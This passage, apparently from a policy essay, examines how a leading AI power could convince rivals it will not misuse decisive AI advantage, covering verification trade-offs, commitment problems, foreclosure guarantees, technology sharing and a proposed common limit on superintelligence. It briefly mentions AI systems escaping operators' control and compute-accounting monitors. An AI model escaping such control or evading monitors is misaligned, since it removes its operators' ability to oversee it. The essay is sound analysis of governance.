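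Their historical cases fit this explanation. Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections after 1991 because it thought the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. This gave him another reason not to prove his innocence. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have revealed how weak its forces were. Naval limits were easier to agree on because spies could count large warships without inspectors. During the Cold War, the superpowers mostly limited weapons that each could monitor from outside the other's territory, and accepted inspections only when they considered the risk fairly small.

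How severe the trade-off is depends on what an agreement limits. A ban on producing nuclear material is easier to check than a ban on making bombs from it, because production happens in a few large plants while bomb-making could happen at many military bases. Some limits on AI would probably also be easier to check than others. Inspectors could check a data center's size and power use without learning much else, but checking what a finished model was doing would fall in Vaynman and Volpe's "dead zone". Even a list of data centers would show a rival where to strike, and inspectors who saw a developer's methods might help their own country catch up.

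Brundage suggests some technical ways to ease this problem. A chip can perform only so many calculations per second, so a developer could account for nearly all of its computing, leaving little unexplained "dark compute". Special hardware might confirm that a model still had certain properties without revealing how it worked. These methods would let a developer prove more for each secret it exposed, but they need more research, and earlier arms control agreements that depended on verification took years to prepare.

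### What different disclosures can do

A leading state can disclose its present capabilities, its plans, its intentions or its safeguards, and these address different problems.

| What the leader reveals | What it can help with | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Present capabilities | Disagreement about who is stronger now | Repeated results also reveal a trend |
| Future plans and forecasts | Doubt about how power will shift | A rival may learn that it is losing ground |
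| Intentions | Doubt about what the leader wants | A dishonest leader would make the same statements |
| Safeguards against misuse | The commitment problem, if the leader can't easily remove them | Inspections may expose secrets, and new rules may suggest new weapons |

If a rival already expects the leader to pull far ahead, a believable plan to stop at a certain level of AI capability could reassure the rival rather than alarm it. But the leader has to show that it will stop, which requires some of the same monitoring as an arms control agreement.

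Statements about intentions are harder to believe when two governments already distrust each other. In Kreps and colleagues' collection, Karl Mueller warns that foreign audiences can almost always find words or actions that confirm their suspicions. When a government's actions don't match its words, these audiences believe the actions.

Developers often use "safeguards" to mean measures that keep an AI system under its operators' control. A rival has good reason to welcome these, because it could also suffer if someone else's AI escaped control. But these safeguards don't limit what the operators can order the system to do, and reliable control might even make a powerful AI more useful for coercion. The leading state would have to accept restrictions on itself to reassure a rival about how it will behave.

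Announcing such restrictions can also reveal too much. Patell and Guest suggest giving Congress more information about America's most secret weapons programs and declaring that AI-derived weapons would be used only in response to aggression, but they warn that these steps could persuade rivals that such weapons are on the way.

### Why restraint is hard to promise

Patell and Guest examine whether the United States could convince its rivals that it would not threaten their survival, even if AI made it easy to do so. In their model, an American government is either restrained or aggressive, and its rival doesn't know which. The government sends a signal, and the rival either attacks or waits. If the rival waits, the United States gains a decisive strategic advantage and chooses whether to use it.

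In this situation, a government can't prove its good intentions by spending money. Suppose a preventive war would cost the United States 2, and an aggressive US government would gain 10 by dominating its rival. A restrained government would spend up to 2 to avoid the war. An aggressive one would spend up to 12, because avoiding the war would also let it gain the 10. The aggressive government would match anything the restrained one was willing to spend, so the rival would learn nothing about which kind it faced. A commitment to future spending fails for the same reason if the government must pay whether or not it behaves well.

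A penalty that the United States suffers only if it breaks its word is more useful. In the example, a penalty of at least 10 would make even an aggressive government hold back, so the rival wouldn't need to know whether the government was aggressive. The penalty could be a loss of reputation, an approach political scientists call tying hands, or a deposit that the United States gets back only if it keeps its word.

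But a large enough penalty may not exist. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a rival if the United States benefited. Other countries usually punish bad behavior by refusing to cooperate later, but a dominant United States might no longer need them. If AI made the country much richer, even a deposit that looks enormous today could become trivial. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem.

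Intentions can also change after the signal. Let p be the chance that a restrained government turns aggressive before it gains its advantage. If war costs the rival c and domination would cost it V, the rival waits only if

p ≤ c/V.

For instance, if domination is five times as bad as war, the rival waits as long as it puts this chance at 20% or less. The formula assumes that a preventive war always removes the danger. If war worked only half the time, the rival would tolerate a chance of up to 40%.

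### Making misuse difficult or impossible

Patell and Guest propose combining many measures that would each be weak alone. A president could appoint military leaders with a record of caution. Developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into their model specifications, which describe how they want their models to behave. Continued diplomacy would let a rival watch for signs that American intentions were changing.

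Congress could also demand a say before the United States strikes first, which would make it harder for a president to break a promise not to. But a law worded like one 2014 bill might not cover an attack by AI-controlled weapons. That bill covered combat operations only if they involved members of the armed forces and lasted, or were likely to last, more than a week. An AI-controlled attack could involve no soldiers and be over much sooner.

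A stronger approach, which Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee, is to make misuse impossible. The United States might build only AI systems that lacked the most dangerous abilities, or that refused to use them against other countries no matter who gave the order. If a rival were sure of this, the commitment problem would disappear, because the United States could not break its promise.

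A leading state could promise that its models will refuse to attack anyone, but developers don't yet know how to make models refuse reliably. The rival would also have to verify that the models it knew about were safe and that there were no secret ones. A model that refused to attack anyone could still do research that led to a new weapon, or help to build a successor without the same limits. Developers might try to lock the limits into every later model, but that could stop them from correcting a dangerous fault.

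Patell and Guest also consider much more speculative arrangements. In one, the United States would place a large number of AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely. If it attacked a rival, the host country could seize or destroy them. With an ordinary deposit, a government can wait for its refund and attack the next day, but the chips could stay abroad indefinitely because the United States could still use them. However, a United States with overwhelming power might take the chips back by force.

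The United States might also build weapons that could fire only after an enemy attack, or systems that would shut down important American assets if it struck first. Both would need sensors that neither side could fool, because an American government might try to fake an enemy attack or an enemy might try to hide a real one. Patell and Guest acknowledge that the United States is very unlikely to accept such limits on its sovereignty today.

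These measures limit what the leader can do with its power, mainly by addressing threats to a rival's survival, but they don't slow the power shift or share its gains. Restraint would therefore remove the strongest reason for an attack but leave a weaker one. Even if the United States convincingly gave up the option of destroying the Chinese state, it could still drive a much harder bargain over Taiwan or trade, which is what Fearon's declining state fears.

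### Why some doubt makes restraint easier

A rival may hold off attacking even if it doesn't fully trust the leader, because it may doubt that the leader will ever gain a decisive advantage. Suppose China thinks there is a 50% chance that AI can give any country such an advantage. If AI can, China sees a 50% chance that the United States will get it, and a 60% chance that the United States would then use it to threaten China's survival. The overall chance of US domination is then 15%. If domination would be five times as bad as war, attacking makes sense only when that chance is above 20%, so China waits.

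If China were certain that the United States would gain the advantage, restraint would have to lower the last figure from 60% to 20%. This is why Patell and Guest think restraint is much more practical when rivals are uncertain. A rival may also expect to catch up eventually, in which case the restrictions only have to last until then.

Disclosure can remove this protection. Suppose new test results convince China that if any country can gain a decisive advantage, it will be the United States. China's estimate of the overall chance that the United States gains this advantage and misuses it rises to 30%, which gives China a reason to attack even though its view of American intentions hasn't changed. To remove that reason, the United States would have to convince China that the chance it would misuse its power is 40% rather than 60%. A government that expects to publish alarming evidence about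 its lead should therefore have its restrictions in place first.

The leader may also have to accept some precautions by its rival. Yoder finds that limited containment can reveal enough about a rising state's aims to prevent war, even when the coming shift in power is large. States with compatible goals still compete somewhat, but preventive war occurs only when the declining state knows the two sides' goals are incompatible. This gives the United States a reason to tolerate some Chinese precautions, such as better-protected nuclear forces, instead of treating them all as signs of hostility.

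Containment might also slow the power shift somewhat. But it might no longer reveal the leader's aims if AI offered a decisive advantage. If limited containment couldn't keep the United States from gaining that advantage, an aggressive American government would have a strong reason to look friendly until it had it.

### Sharing technology with a laggard

A leader can also share some of its gains with its rival. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a race in which the leader shares some of its discoveries and the laggard agrees not to pursue the most dangerous technology. Stafford and Trager compare this to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which nuclear powers help other countries with civilian nuclear technology in return for a promise not to build weapons. About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons, but only nine have done so. Stafford and Trager think this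 help is one reason the rest have not, along with others such as protection by nuclear-armed allies.

Paying the laggard to stay out of the race wouldn't work as well as sharing discoveries with it. If the laggard stayed out in return for regular payments, it would fall further behind until it could no longer compete, and the leader would then have no reason to keep paying. The laggard can foresee this, so it would refuse the deal. It would accept a single large payment, but it could then keep racing. Shared discoveries keep the laggard close enough to start racing again, which gives the leader a continuing reason to honor the deal.

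When the rewards for winning are high, a deal to share may work only if the gap between the leader and the laggard is neither too large nor too small. A leader that is far ahead may have little to fear from the laggard and so no reason to share, while a laggard that is nearly level may prefer to keep racing. Stafford and Trager also find that such deals can hold even when neither side can monitor the other perfectly.

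This remedy shares the gains from AI and can keep the gap from widening. But the leader would still probably be the first to build the most powerful AI. In the model, the laggard threatens to resume the race, not to attack. If the leader then gained a decisive advantage, that threat would become worthless just when the laggard most needed it. American export controls also work against this remedy.

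### Making military AI easier to recognize

In Vaynman and Volpe's "AI cartel", leading states and companies would set common rules for AI in weapons. They might put digital watermarks in military AI, run it on special hardware or keep it on separate networks, so that inspectors could more easily distinguish it from civilian AI.

Governments have created such differences before, though not always on purpose. In the 1960s, the United States and the Soviet Union deployed long-range missiles and space rockets in similar ways. By the 1970s, they had put the missiles in hardened underground silos to protect them, while the space rockets stayed above ground, so observers could easily tell the two apart.

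Companies might join the cartel to win military contracts or keep access to markets. American chemical companies had a similar reason to take part in the Chemical Weapons Convention, because exclusion from regulated markets could have cost them $600 million a year.

A watermark would show that a marked system was military, but an army could cheat by leaving the mark off, so a missing mark wouldn't prove that a system was civilian. The cartel would therefore still need the audits that Vaynman and Volpe propose, which would bring back some of the trade-off between proof and security.

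The cartel would make military AI easier to see without necessarily limiting how much of it each country had, so it would mostly reveal the power shift rather than prevent it. Vaynman and Volpe also say it could work only if reaching AGI first didn't give a country a massive advantage, and if secret cheating brought only small, short-lived gains. They expect the United States and China to stay roughly level. Their plan therefore suits a close competition much better than one in which a country is pulling far ahead.

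### A common limit on superintelligence

On November 30, 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that developers would need safeguards before each step up in capability. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, reports that the limits could loosen as safety techniques improved and people became more capable. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control of the future, and that every leading developer should be willing to make the same commitment.

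Their main concern is human control, but a common limit could also slow a shift in power between countries. Suppose American developers reached the limit and stopped, while Chinese developers six months behind kept working at the same pace. The gap would close in about six months, and China would have much less reason to fear falling permanently behind.

This would work only if the limit was below the level at which AI gives a country a decisive advantage. How the limit is raised would matter too. If developers could move to a higher limit as soon as they had shown that their safeguards were good enough, the country with the best safety research might go first every time and keep its lead. Chinese leaders might then see the rules as a way to preserve American dominance.

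The proposal is also a weak promise so far, because OpenAI could change its mind and can't bind its competitors or the American government. Senior staff at several leading developers, including Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged part of the problem in a 2026 statement. They warned that every company and country faces pressure not to slow down alone, and that the tools to coordinate don't yet exist, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

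A binding agreement would need a measure of capability that both countries trusted, and the perplexity figures that OpenAI favors are not yet comparable between companies. Inspectors would also need enough access to catch a developer that secretly exceeded the limit, but not so much that their country could steal or sabotage the models. Until both governments accept a measure and inspections like these, the proposal doesn't slow the power shift. It could even worry China more, because it shows that a leading American developer considers superintelligence close enough to need limits.
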